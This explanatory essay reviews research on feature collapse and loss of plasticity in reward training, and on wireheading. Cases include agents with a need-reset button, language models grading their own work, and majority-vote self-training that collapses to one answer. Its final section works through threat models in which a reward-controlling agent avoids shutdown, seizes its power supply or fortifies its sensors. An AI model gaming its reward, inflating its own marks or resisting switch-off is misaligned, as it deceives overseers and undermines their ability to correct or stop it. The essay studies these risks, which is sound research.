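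If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, two states with the same predicted mean will differ by about 0.11 on average, so the distances can't all fall to zero. Liang and colleagues' agents did better than earlier ones on robot and maze tasks. But random variation separates identical states as much as different ones, so it gives the network no information about which distinctions to keep.

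### Do game-playing networks lose distinctions too?

Most networks don't use bisimulation distance, but they may still lose the ability to learn new distinctions. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) measured this loss in two ways in agents that learned to play Atari video games by predicting value.

The first was how well a network could fit new targets. They saved copies of each network during training, trained each copy to predict an arbitrary new set of numbers, and measured its error after a fixed amount of training. In most of the games they tested, copies saved later had modestly higher error.

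The second was feature rank, which counts the independent ways a network's features vary. Suppose three states have the features (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). The second number is always twice the first, so the rank is 1. Adjusting only the network's final layer could give these states values of 10, 20 and 30, but not 10, 50 and 20. Lyle and colleagues calculated the rank from 5,000 states at a time and ignored variation below a small threshold.

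They compared Pong, where points come often, with Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. They trained each type of agent three times on each game, for 200 million frames. Feature rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, and some agents' features collapsed almost completely. One type of agent also had to predict made-up rewards, and it kept a higher feature rank and scored better in Montezuma's Revenge.

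Networks became worse at fitting new targets even in games with frequent rewards, so rare reward can't be the only cause of that decline. Across the games tested, loss of feature rank was more closely tied to rare reward, although a wider test on 57 games found some loss of rank in most of them.

A simplified model suggests why features collapse. In one version, each feature of a state ends up as a fixed random number multiplied by the state's value. Lyle and colleagues proved that if the reward is always 0, every feature goes to 0. If the reward is always 1 and γ is 0.9, every state has a value of 10. If the random numbers were 0.5, −1 and 2, every state would have the features 5, −10 and 20.

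The model assumes an unlimited number of outputs, and it merges states of equal value even when rewards vary. Real networks don't follow the model exactly, but it shows how predicting a constant value can push features together.

Lyle and colleagues' remedy, Initial Feature Regularization, added ten outputs to the network and trained them to match a scaled-up copy of their initial values. This improved overall results across the 57 games, especially in Montezuma's Revenge. One agent that had never scored in that game began to score while still exploring by occasionally choosing a random action, so poor exploration couldn't have been the whole reason for its earlier failure.

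The remedy slowed learning in some other games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the final hidden layer reduced the slowdown, perhaps because the network then had room for both old and new features.

These agents started with random features, so those that never scored lost distinctions they had not yet learned to use. A more direct test would be to train an agent to play Pong, give it a constant reward for a while and then bring back the points. If it then learned more slowly than a new agent, the constant reward would probably have damaged its ability to learn. But a collapse isn't always permanent. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent's features collapsed and later recovered, and it then learned the game.

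### Can networks lose this ability when rewards vary?

Networks can also become worse at learning just from training for a long time, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse. Every task had clear right and wrong answers, so low contrast in the feedback wasn't the cause.

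The same thing happened to a simulated ant that earned rewards for moving forward. When its surroundings never changed, its performance still collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps. By 20 million steps it was failing every time. Most of the units in its network had become inactive, its connections had grown steadily stronger and its features had become less varied. Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the loss by regularly resetting a few little-used units to random values and adding a slight penalty for strong connections.

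A fall in feature rank therefore doesn't show that low reward contrast caused it, and such a fall doesn't always change what a network does. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found that some learning rates (the size of each training update) caused rank to collapse in the later layers of a web-browsing model. In a larger model, the rank of the later layers fell to about two, but the model's top prediction stayed the same in 78–95% of cases.

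### Does learning to predict protect a network?

Like the model-based program that learned the layout of a maze, networks can learn distinctions without reward by predicting what they will observe. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) notes that networks trained only to predict try to capture everything predictable in an observation. This wastes effort on details irrelevant to the current task, though some of them may matter if the task changes.

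Before any reward training, language models are pretrained to predict the next token in huge amounts of text, so they have to distinguish between words and situations that lead to different continuations. Reward training therefore starts with a network that already makes many useful distinctions, whereas the Atari agents started with random features.

Prediction doesn't guarantee that a network will keep learning well, though. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained small language models on eight languages in a repeating cycle and regularly tested how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. The two smallest models began to get worse at this after the first round, and a model with 83 million parameters after the seventh. Models trained on a constant mix of the languages also got worse. None of the models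 received rewards, so this too was loss of plasticity, not collapse from low contrast.

Pretraining also usually ends before reward training begins, so prediction may no longer maintain the distinctions. The closest evidence of what can happen next comes from *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much a model's written reasoning depended on the prompt. In what the paper calls template collapse, the model uses the same stock phrases for every prompt, so its reasoning provides no information about the prompt, however varied the phrases are.

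They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. At each step, they sorted the prompts into four groups by how much rewards varied between attempts at the same prompt. Each of four runs used only one of these groups.

| Variation in reward | Puzzles solved | Dependence on the prompt | Variety of reasoning (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
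| Second highest | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Second lowest | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

With the least varied rewards, the model's reasoning was still fairly diverse but depended less on the puzzle. These final figures don't show whether the model lost an ability or failed to gain one. However, when Wang and colleagues tracked ordinary training over time, the reasoning's dependence on the prompt fell early, before the success rate did, so the model apparently lost something it had started with.

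Their explanation is that low variation in rewards weakens their effect on training, while the penalty for drifting from the starting model and the bonus for varied choices stay as strong as before. The bonus could plausibly make reasoning more generic, but the penalty should help preserve the starting model's responses to different prompts. Changing the strength of either had less effect on dependence than discarding prompts with low variation, so random noise in the updates may also play a part.

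Discarding those prompts raised the average success rate for every model and training method tested, though it worsened results on some individual tasks. In ordinary training on Sokoban, the 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9%.

Nearly uniform rewards don't always cause visible damage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that trained on real software bugs and almost never fixed one, so nearly every group of attempts earned only zeros. After 146 steps, it had learned to fix no new bugs, but its choices were as varied as before and its average reward was roughly the same. This was a single short run, and the network could have changed internally without changing its average reward.

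Neither experiment shows that low reward contrast makes a language model's features collapse. Wang and colleagues measured the text a model wrote, but a model could represent two puzzles differently while writing the same reasoning for both. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts that effective rank, a measure similar to feature rank, should fall as rewards become more alike, but leaves measuring this during training to future work.

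## What do artificial agents do when they can set their own reward?

A program has little to learn from when all rewards are nearly the same. A program that can set its own reward has almost the opposite problem, at least at first, because one easy action brings a much higher reward than the others. In experiments on such programs, some agents behaved almost at random, and one language model gave itself undeserved marks but kept its skill at arithmetic. Other language models began giving the same answer to every question.

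### What did agents do with a button that reset their needs?

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three artificial needs and rewarded them for relieving those needs, somewhat as eating relieves hunger. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It could see only nearby squares and had seven possible actions.

The needs were to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5 and grew slightly at every step. A view that was new to the agent lowered the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door brought the matching need down to 0. Metoyer combined the needs into one number, the drive, and rewarded the agent for lowering it:

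drive = (need to explore)² + (need to pick up)² + (need to open)²

relief reward = drive before the step − drive after the step

The drive starts at 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key immediately removes one of the three terms, so the relief reward is about 0.25. When the agent does nothing useful, its needs grow and the relief reward is slightly negative. The agent also gets a task reward for reaching the goal, ranging from close to 1 for a quick solution to 0.1 for one that takes all 640 steps.

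In some runs, Metoyer turned an action that normally did nothing into a reset button that set all three needs to 0. The agents learned by PPO, a common policy gradient method. They solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts near the end of training. They solved a second task, which involved a key, a locked door and a ball, in none of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it.

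### Was the button worth more than the task?

Pressing the button could never earn as much as solving the task. Suppose an attempt lasts ten steps and D₀, D₁ and so on are the values of the drive. The total relief reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₉ − D₁₀) = D₀ − D₁₀

When the rewards are added up, all the drive's values between the first and last cancel. The drive can't fall below 0, so the total reward can't exceed the drive's starting value of 0.75, however long the attempt lasts or however often the agent presses the button. Discounting later rewards doesn't raise this cap.

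Pressing repeatedly gains nothing because the needs have to grow before the agent can relieve them. Suppose all three needs grow from 0 to 0.1 over 16 steps. The drive rises to 3 × 0.1² = 0.03, so the agent loses 0.03. Another press only recovers that 0.03.

A typical layout takes 17 steps to solve, which earns a task reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. An agent could press the button once for 0.75 and then solve the task, earning about 1.7 before discounting. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that every one had a route that solved the task and was worth more than 0.75. In the best routes that used the button, the agent pressed it once or twice and then went on to the goal.

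These routes yielded a discounted reward of at least 1.46 in the main task. The trained agents with the button typically earned only 0.69–0.72, so they were failing even by the reward they were trained on. But Metoyer did this check after the experiments, and it assumes that an agent can see the whole grid.

### Why did the agents behave almost at random?

Olds's rats pressed their pedal thousands of times an hour, but Metoyer's agents didn't settle on the button and instead chose among their seven actions almost at random. In the four sets of runs with the button, median policy entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94, close to the maximum of ln 7, or about 1.946. Without the button, it was between 0.07 and 1.14. The agents picked up the key in 73–92% of attempts but opened the door in only 14–17%.

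The agents learned to press the button more often when needs grew quickly. Depending on the training settings, they pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 27% or 19% when needs grew quickly. An agent choosing at random would press it on about 14% of steps. The trained agents collected 93–96% of the possible relief reward.

Metoyer suggests that the button made it too easy for an agent to keep its needs low by acting at random. A random agent would press it about 91 times in a full attempt. The frequent small rewards for pressing might also hide the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this explanation.

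The button also removes much of the reward for making progress. With the button, the agents' average drive was about 0.03, which is what three needs of 0.1 would produce. At that level, picking up the key gives a reward of only about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at the start. The agents without the button seem to have relied on these rewards, because they learned just as fast when their needs never grew back and each useful step was rewarded only once.

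This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the button did more than cancel the benefit of having needs. In one setting, agents that received only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. Agents that also had needs and the button solved 1 of 20, although they could earn the same task reward.

Charging for each press restored learning in the same setting:

| Cost per press | Runs solved |
|---|---|
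| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

When each press of the button subtracted 0.01 from their reward, the agents typically pressed it 27 times per attempt and lost 0.27, which left them most of the relief reward. With a penalty of 0.1, the same number of presses would have subtracted 2.70. Metoyer had expected only 3 of 20 runs to succeed with this larger penalty. Agents still learned more slowly than without the button, and in seven of the runs they kept pressing it at least once per attempt.

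### Did the agents lose a skill?

Most of the agents reached the goal by chance and never learned to reach it reliably. In 79 of the 80 runs, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but in 77 of those it went on to fail. Only seven of the 77 showed a clear decline after partial learning, meaning that the success rate reached at least 10% and then fell to half its peak or lower. The training records therefore didn't support Metoyer's initial view that the agents had learned the task and then unlearned it because of the button.

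The experiment therefore shows that a self-supplied reward can stop an agent from learning a skill. To test whether it can also make an agent lose a skill it has already learned, researchers could train agents without the button until they solve the task, then add the button.

Agents without the reset button sometimes relieved a need by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. In the main task, none did this when needs grew slowly, but 18 of 20 did at one of the faster rates. At the fastest rate, their total relief reward was below −1.2 because their other two needs stayed high. In the second task, agents tried this early in training and almost all gave it up. Repeatedly dropping the key looks more like the narrow behaviour of a rat at a pedal than anything the reset button produced.

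The results need independent replication. Metoyer is the paper's only author, and both tasks used small grids and the same learning method. That method included a small bonus for varied choices, which may have helped keep the agents' choices close to random. The program that detected relief also missed door openings during the first attempt in each copy of the task.

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds of experiments, although outsiders can't confirm when they were written. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed, including the predictions that the key-dropping trick would appear in both tasks and that growing needs would make agents learn faster. Reporting these failures makes the paper more credible, but they also show how hard the agents were to predict.

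### What happens when language models mark their own work?

The wireheading was more direct when Africa and Ting rewarded language models with their own marks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two fairly small models, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions:

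- **Control:** the model answered, and an outside measure of quality set its reward.
- **Honest:** the model also marked its answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model marked its answer, and that mark was the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade models had the same marking instructions, so if only the Selfgrade models gave themselves unusually high marks, control over the reward would be the likely cause.

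Their proof that cheating pays best, mentioned earlier, assumes that cheating is always possible and always earns the maximum reward of 1, while honest actions average at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that always cheats has a value of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that acts honestly once and then does as well as possible gets at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r

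Since r is less than 1, cheating is always better, so the best policy never marks honestly. Metoyer's button doesn't fit these assumptions, because a second press straight after the first gives almost no reward. The best policy in Metoyer's tasks therefore still reached the goal.

When the model gives itself full marks, a good answer earns the same reward as nonsense, so the proof doesn't imply that the model's answers will be bad. The reward varies with the mark but is close to uniform across answers, unless better answers lead the model to give itself higher marks.

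Llama's accuracy on summaries stayed near 0.05 in the Selfgrade condition even as its reward neared the maximum, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Accuracy here measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right. The Selfgrade model's accuracy seems to have stayed low throughout training, which suggests that the model more likely failed to improve than lost skill.

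Models overrated their summaries even when the marks didn't affect their reward. The average mark exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 in the Honest condition and 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition, so control over the reward added roughly 0.37. For film reviews, the Selfgrade gap was only about 0.20, perhaps because it is clearer in that task whether an answer is right.

Mistral also gave itself inflated marks for arithmetic, but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat cheating and doing the task as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition, a right answer earned extra reward only if it raised the mark. A simpler explanation is that the model could already do some arithmetic and nothing in the reward pushed it to change its answers.

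The experiment covers only two small models and a very simple way to cheat. It shows that an inflated reward and a working skill can coexist, but not how often they do.

### Can a model come to give every question the same answer?

Language models can also determine their own reward indirectly, without grading their answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The training procedure treated the most common answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it.

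This worked well at first. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy on separate competition problems roughly doubled, improving about as fast as with a real answer key. But accuracy peaked after about 400–600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the model's own measure of success shot up. A model trained with the answer key kept improving.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by meaningless text. One problem asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Before training, the model had begun to work through it sensibly. Afterwards it wrote the word "espionage" and the answer 1. (The correct answer is 8.)

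This can happen because the reward depends only on how many answers agree. If 24 of 32 answers agree, the average reward is 0.75. If all 32 agree, it is 1, whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that always answers "1" therefore gets a perfect score on every problem without reading any of them. Solving every problem correctly gives the same score but takes much more work.

Once the model has reached this point, it is also hard for it to leave, because every group of answers has zero variance.

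This is a severe loss of discrimination, but measuring how varied the model's text is could miss it. Only the final answer had stopped depending on the question, and entropy was high because the meaningless words were almost random.

The collapse doesn't always happen within a given amount of training. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on 30 competition problems, it settled on a single answer for nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high, so the answers must still have differed between problems. Training on the easiest third of DAPO also avoided collapse for three passes through the data. So did using fixed majority answers from the original model, which kept the model from changing what counted as correct during training.

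The breakdown may also affect fewer abilities than it appears to. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on programming and general knowledge after majority-vote training had collapsed on mathematics. The models scored about as well as they had before the collapse, and their reasoning stayed largely structured. They seemed to have learned to insert a consistent wrong answer at the end. The meaningless text in Shafayat's experiment suggests more widespread damage, but the two experiments may have stopped at different stages of collapse.

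### Why does agreeing with yourself make errors permanent?

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that majority voting mostly makes a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often. If each round of training ran until the model had fully adjusted to the current majority answer, the odds of that answer would be multiplied by e^(1/β) each round, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model at the start of the round. With a β of 1 and a starting probability of 60%, the answer's probability would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real training moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

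This helps if the majority is right, but if the correct answer started at 40%, the same three rounds would reduce it to 3%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. For 22 of them, the model just became surer of the answer it already preferred. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong. Training on a problem that the model kept getting wrong could still help it solve a different one.

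More exploration doesn't necessarily help. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that when exploration treats all answers alike, the order of their probabilities doesn't change. Such exploration can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make it the majority answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that agreement doesn't independently guarantee that an answer is correct.

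He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can calculate from its own output, and all of them led to early gains and later decline. Even with the most stable settings they found, majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps. But the models failed in different ways:

- Majority voting and a measure of certainty caused a gradual decline.
- Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers very short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, ten tokens have a combined probability of 0.35, while a hundred have one of 0.00003.
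- Rewarding low average entropy made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

### Why would all the problems end up with one answer?

Growing confidence explains why the network gets stuck on one answer to each problem, but not why it gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that problems influence each other because they share parts of the network. For instance, a preference for the number 1 affects every answer at once.

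Suppose each problem has two possible answers, plus and minus, and the model writes three answers per problem. If the probability of plus is p, the average push towards plus is

push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

If p is 0.6 on one problem and 0.4 on another, their pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel out in any part of the network that both problems share. If a chance update then makes plus slightly more likely on both, raising the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. The net push is now positive, which makes plus even more likely.

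An already confident model resists this. If the probabilities start at 0.95 and 0.05 and the same kind of update raises them to 0.96 and 0.06, the pushes are about 0.035 and −0.050, so the shared preference for plus falls. In Ding's model, the danger exists while the probabilities are between about 0.21 and 0.79.

Adding more problems makes collapse more likely because each problem gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to become confident about any one of them. The shared preference, meanwhile, grows as fast as before. Ding notes that He et al. found training stable with 128 or fewer problems but not with 512 or more.

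To test the theory, Ding trained a small network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained it first on correct answers, then with majority-vote rewards. In many runs, the network lost the skill it had partly learned and gave the same answer to every input, so the reward approached 1 while accuracy fell to chance.

Ding then built a version in which swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the network's preference. This removed the shared push towards one answer, and the network never collapsed. Adding the push back made it collapse again. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. However, predictions based on the untrained network were right in only 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk of collapse.

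A network can also lose accuracy without settling on a single answer. When Ding added a bonus for using both answers equally often, the network kept giving different answers to different inputs, but its choices followed a pattern unrelated to the sums, and accuracy still fell to chance.

### Which outcomes show a loss of ability?

| How the agent affected its reward | What it came to do | Evidence of a lost skill |
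|---|---|---|
| Reset its needs (Metoyer) | Acted almost at random | Weak: most agents never learned the task |
| Marked its own summaries (Africa and Ting) | Gave high marks to poor summaries | Weak: accuracy was low throughout |
| Marked its own arithmetic (Africa and Ting) | Inflated its marks but got 75% right | None clear |
| Voted on the right answer (Shafayat and colleagues) | Gave one answer to every problem | Strong: accuracy rose, then collapsed |

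The difference may depend on what an agent has to change to get more reward. A model that marks its own work can raise the mark without changing its answers, so it can keep an existing skill. With majority voting, the model can raise its reward only by making its answers agree, which can directly weaken its tendency to respond differently to different problems. Metoyer's agents started with no skill, and the button gave them most of the available relief before they acquired one.

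Even the strongest case shows lost performance more clearly than lost ability. The pigeons that failed when every correct choice earned grain recovered once the outcomes differed. Researchers could run a similar test on a collapsed model by giving it and the original model worked solutions to a few problems and comparing how fast they learn. Only going back to grading answers against a key might be a poor test, because nearly every group of answers would be entirely wrong and so earn the same reward.

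## Would a capable agent that controls its own reward stay capable?

None of the small agents and language models that set their own reward in these experiments had to protect it. A more capable agent might have to, because people could switch it off or repair its reward system. On one view, an agent that has given itself maximal reward has no reason to do or learn anything else. On another view, it still needs knowledge, planning and resources to keep that reward secure.

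### What is left to do at maximum reward?

Tomasik supports the first view for simple learners. He expects a learner that happens to find the equivalent of a drug to get stuck and accomplish little. Without something like boredom, he writes, it may keep exploiting the same source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. The rats that gave up food for brain stimulation were moving toward a similar outcome.

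The case for the second view starts from the total reward an agent can expect. Suppose an agent gives itself a reward of 1 at every step, and after each step there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. Its expected total is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

If the agent halves the risk to 0.5%, the total doubles to 200. Its reward is the same at every step, but its actions still differ greatly in value because some keep it running longer.

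Such an agent would give up reward for a while. Suppose it could halve the risk by spending 30 steps on a backup power supply, during which it earns no reward. It has a 74% chance of surviving those steps, so the plan is worth 0.74 × 200, or about 148, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The plan would still be better if it took 68 steps.

An agent that cares mainly about the near future would choose differently. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected total reward is about 9.2 at a risk of 1% and 9.6 at 0.5%, so halving the risk is not worth even one step without reward. Wireheading is therefore much more likely to limit itself in an agent that plans only a few steps ahead.

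Caring about the distant future isn't enough for an agent to avoid being switched off, though. An agent that learns only from its own rewards would get a reward of 1 at every step until the switch-off, and after that it couldn't learn anything. It would have to predict the switch-off from other evidence, or have learned from earlier attempts that ended early.

### What would agents do with a delusion box?

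In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave an early version of the argument that a wirehead would stay alert. They considered four agents based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations and chooses the best plan. No real computer could run AIXI. Each of the four agents writes the program for a delusion box, a device that can alter the agent's observations before they reach it.

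The reinforcement-learning agent observes a reward figure along with other information about the world. It can program the box to replace the reward figure with 1, the maximum. Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step, while not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, being more than two-thirds sure that the box is real is enough.

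The goal-seeking agent tries to observe that it has achieved a goal, and the value of success halves with each step of delay. If it can fake the observations in three steps but would need ten to achieve the goal, faking is worth 1/8 and achieving the goal is worth 1/1,024. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation, so it makes the box produce something predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to get observations that rule out as many explanations of the world as possible. Faked observations give it no information about the world outside the box, so they are of no lasting use to it.

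| Agent | Does it keep using the box? | What it sees while using the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Yes | The real world, with a false reward |
| Goal-seeking | Yes | Faked observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Predictable observations |
| Knowledge-seeking | No | – |

Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, have to replace their observations, so they blind themselves. Whether wireheading destroys an agent's ability to discriminate could therefore depend on which signal the agent has to falsify.

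Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agents' code, so that an agent could in effect die. They compared the reinforcement-learning agent with a "survival agent", whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original agent was a simpleton that always took the same action and received a reward of 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent behaved exactly like the best survival agent, because it could get a reward of 1 for as long as its code survived.

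The prediction-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because to learn about threats it has to look at the real world, where it will make prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might first make sure it can use the box safely, for instance by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

Trying to survive can also make an agent less adaptable. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step. Once the survival agent considers deletion likely enough, it never tries the action again, even though it can still reason perfectly. It therefore wouldn't find out if the action later became harmless or useful.

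Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results but don't formally prove them. They also assume much of what a sceptic would question. Their reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions using a formula that works equally well however long the reward stays at 1, so the agent's ability can't decline. A neural network whose rewards also adjust its connections might lose ability under the same constant reward.

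### Would it need ever more resources?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the argument to goals that look easy to satisfy. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming more certain that there really are ten than by stopping. An agent with maximal reward could likewise keep trying to become more certain that its reward was safe. *Superintelligence 12* also says that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investments less attractive.

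*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) explains how an agent might come to want control of its reward. When people send a reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this conclusion, because any correction also reaches the agent as a change in its reward.

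The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a smile. To find out whether the reward depends on people smiling or only on what the camera detects, the agent could glue a photograph of a smiling person to the camera. If the reward still came, the agent would have an easy way to get it and a reason to stop anyone from removing the photograph.

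The Oxford article also contrasts an agent's control of its reward with heroin addiction, on the grounds that there is no reason for such a stimulus to impair an advanced agent's thinking. Cohen expects the agent to use more and more energy to build an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors, even against the remote possibility of a comet. People could then run short of energy for necessities such as growing food.

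The argument depends on six assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for how its environment works. Cohen defends this assumption in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Another is that such an agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win, as Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* puts it. The argument would also fail if the agent began almost certain that only real smiles counted, or if testing the camera required giving up too much reward.

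An agent that wants security may not want unlimited security. Suppose it counts only the reward from the next 1,000 steps. Cutting the risk of a switch-off from 1 in 10,000 per step to 1 in 20,000 raises its expected reward from about 952 to 975, or 2.5%. The agent would accept the extra protection if it could get it without losing any reward, but not if it meant giving up 30 steps of reward.

Seeking power can also be dangerous for the agent. Suppose it expects a total reward of 100 if it stays quiet. Seizing its own power supply would cut the risk to 0.1% per step and raise the total to 1,000, but people would switch it off at once if the attempt failed. The attempt is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of success. A strong agent might therefore make the attempt when a weaker one with the same aim might stay quiet.

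Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the broader claim that agents with many different goals would all seek power. He argues that no leading defence of it establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. His criticism applies mainly to the fortress, since an agent could protect its reward competently without trying to control everything around it.

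### Would its skills last?

An agent might lose its skills even if it needs them to guard its reward. This depends partly on whether it is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* notes that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, whereas people go on learning while they act. If training has ended, taking control of the reward can't change the agent's network, so the agent should keep its skills. It could still respond to new information held in its memory, much as a language model responds to a new prompt.

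If the agent is still learning from reward, its skills might fade as described earlier, either through a penalty for drifting from the starting model or through the merging of features. The agent could then lose a distinction it would need later, such as the difference between a routine inspection and an attempt to switch it off.

The skills are safer if the agent stores what it knows about the world separately and updates it by predicting what it will observe. Suppose the guards at its data centre start arriving at noon instead of midnight. The reward is still 1, so the agent has no reward error to learn from. But if it expected an empty building at noon, it would notice its mistake and could change its plan before it lost anything. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent has this advantage because it changes only the reward figure and keeps learning from everything else it sees.

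An agent that controls its own reward might keep only the skills that help it protect that reward. A system built to translate documents could stay very good at recognising intruders while its translations got worse, because good translations would no longer increase its reward.

### Would a capable agent choose to wirehead?

Some agents might see that they could control their reward and choose not to. Tomasik expects this of agents with goals about the outside world. He imagines a parent who gives her own happiness a weight of 1 and each of her two children's happiness a weight of 0.5. She could enter a machine that would make her believe that she and her family were perfectly happy.

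Suppose she values each of her two children's happiness half as much as her own. Her happiness is 5 and each child's is 8, so the total is 5 + 4 + 4 = 13. In the machine, her happiness would rise to 10, but without her care each child's would fall to 1. By her present beliefs, the total would be 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, so she should refuse. Once inside, she would believe that everyone was at 10 and calculate the total as 10 + 5 + 5 = 20. An agent that based its decision on that later total would enter the machine.

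Bill Hibbard defends a similar design in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*. His agent would judge outcomes by its model of the world instead of by a reward signal. The model has to be accurate. Hibbard's example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. An agent of this kind would have good reason to stay discerning, but only because it hadn't wireheaded. Yampolskiy is less confident in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, and concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability.

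The AI researcher Alex Turner has raised the more basic objection that trained agents need not aim at reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits led to it, which need not include thoughts of reward. Suppose people reward a robot for putting litter in a bin. Training strengthens routines such as noticing a can and picking it up. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers reward, it may not want to press it. It might even foresee that pressing it would teach it to press again, leaving the litter on the floor.

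In his essay, Cohen replies that an agent can't be good at getting reward in general without trying to get it. He accepts that a chess program could earn plenty of reward just by trying to win. But an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each, must work out what produces reward and then do it. He argues that once the agent found that this worked, it would try it elsewhere too. His opponents point out that people don't usually try to maximise dopamine. He answers that people also have innate drives, such as sexual attraction, that they didn't learn from reward.

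Cohen thinks this settles the matter, but using reward as evidence is different from wanting it for its own sake. One student may use her exam marks to find out what she has misunderstood, with no wish to forge them, while another wants only the marks. Both might study equally hard until they had a chance to change the marks themselves. Researchers could test an agent for this difference by making it choose between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task.

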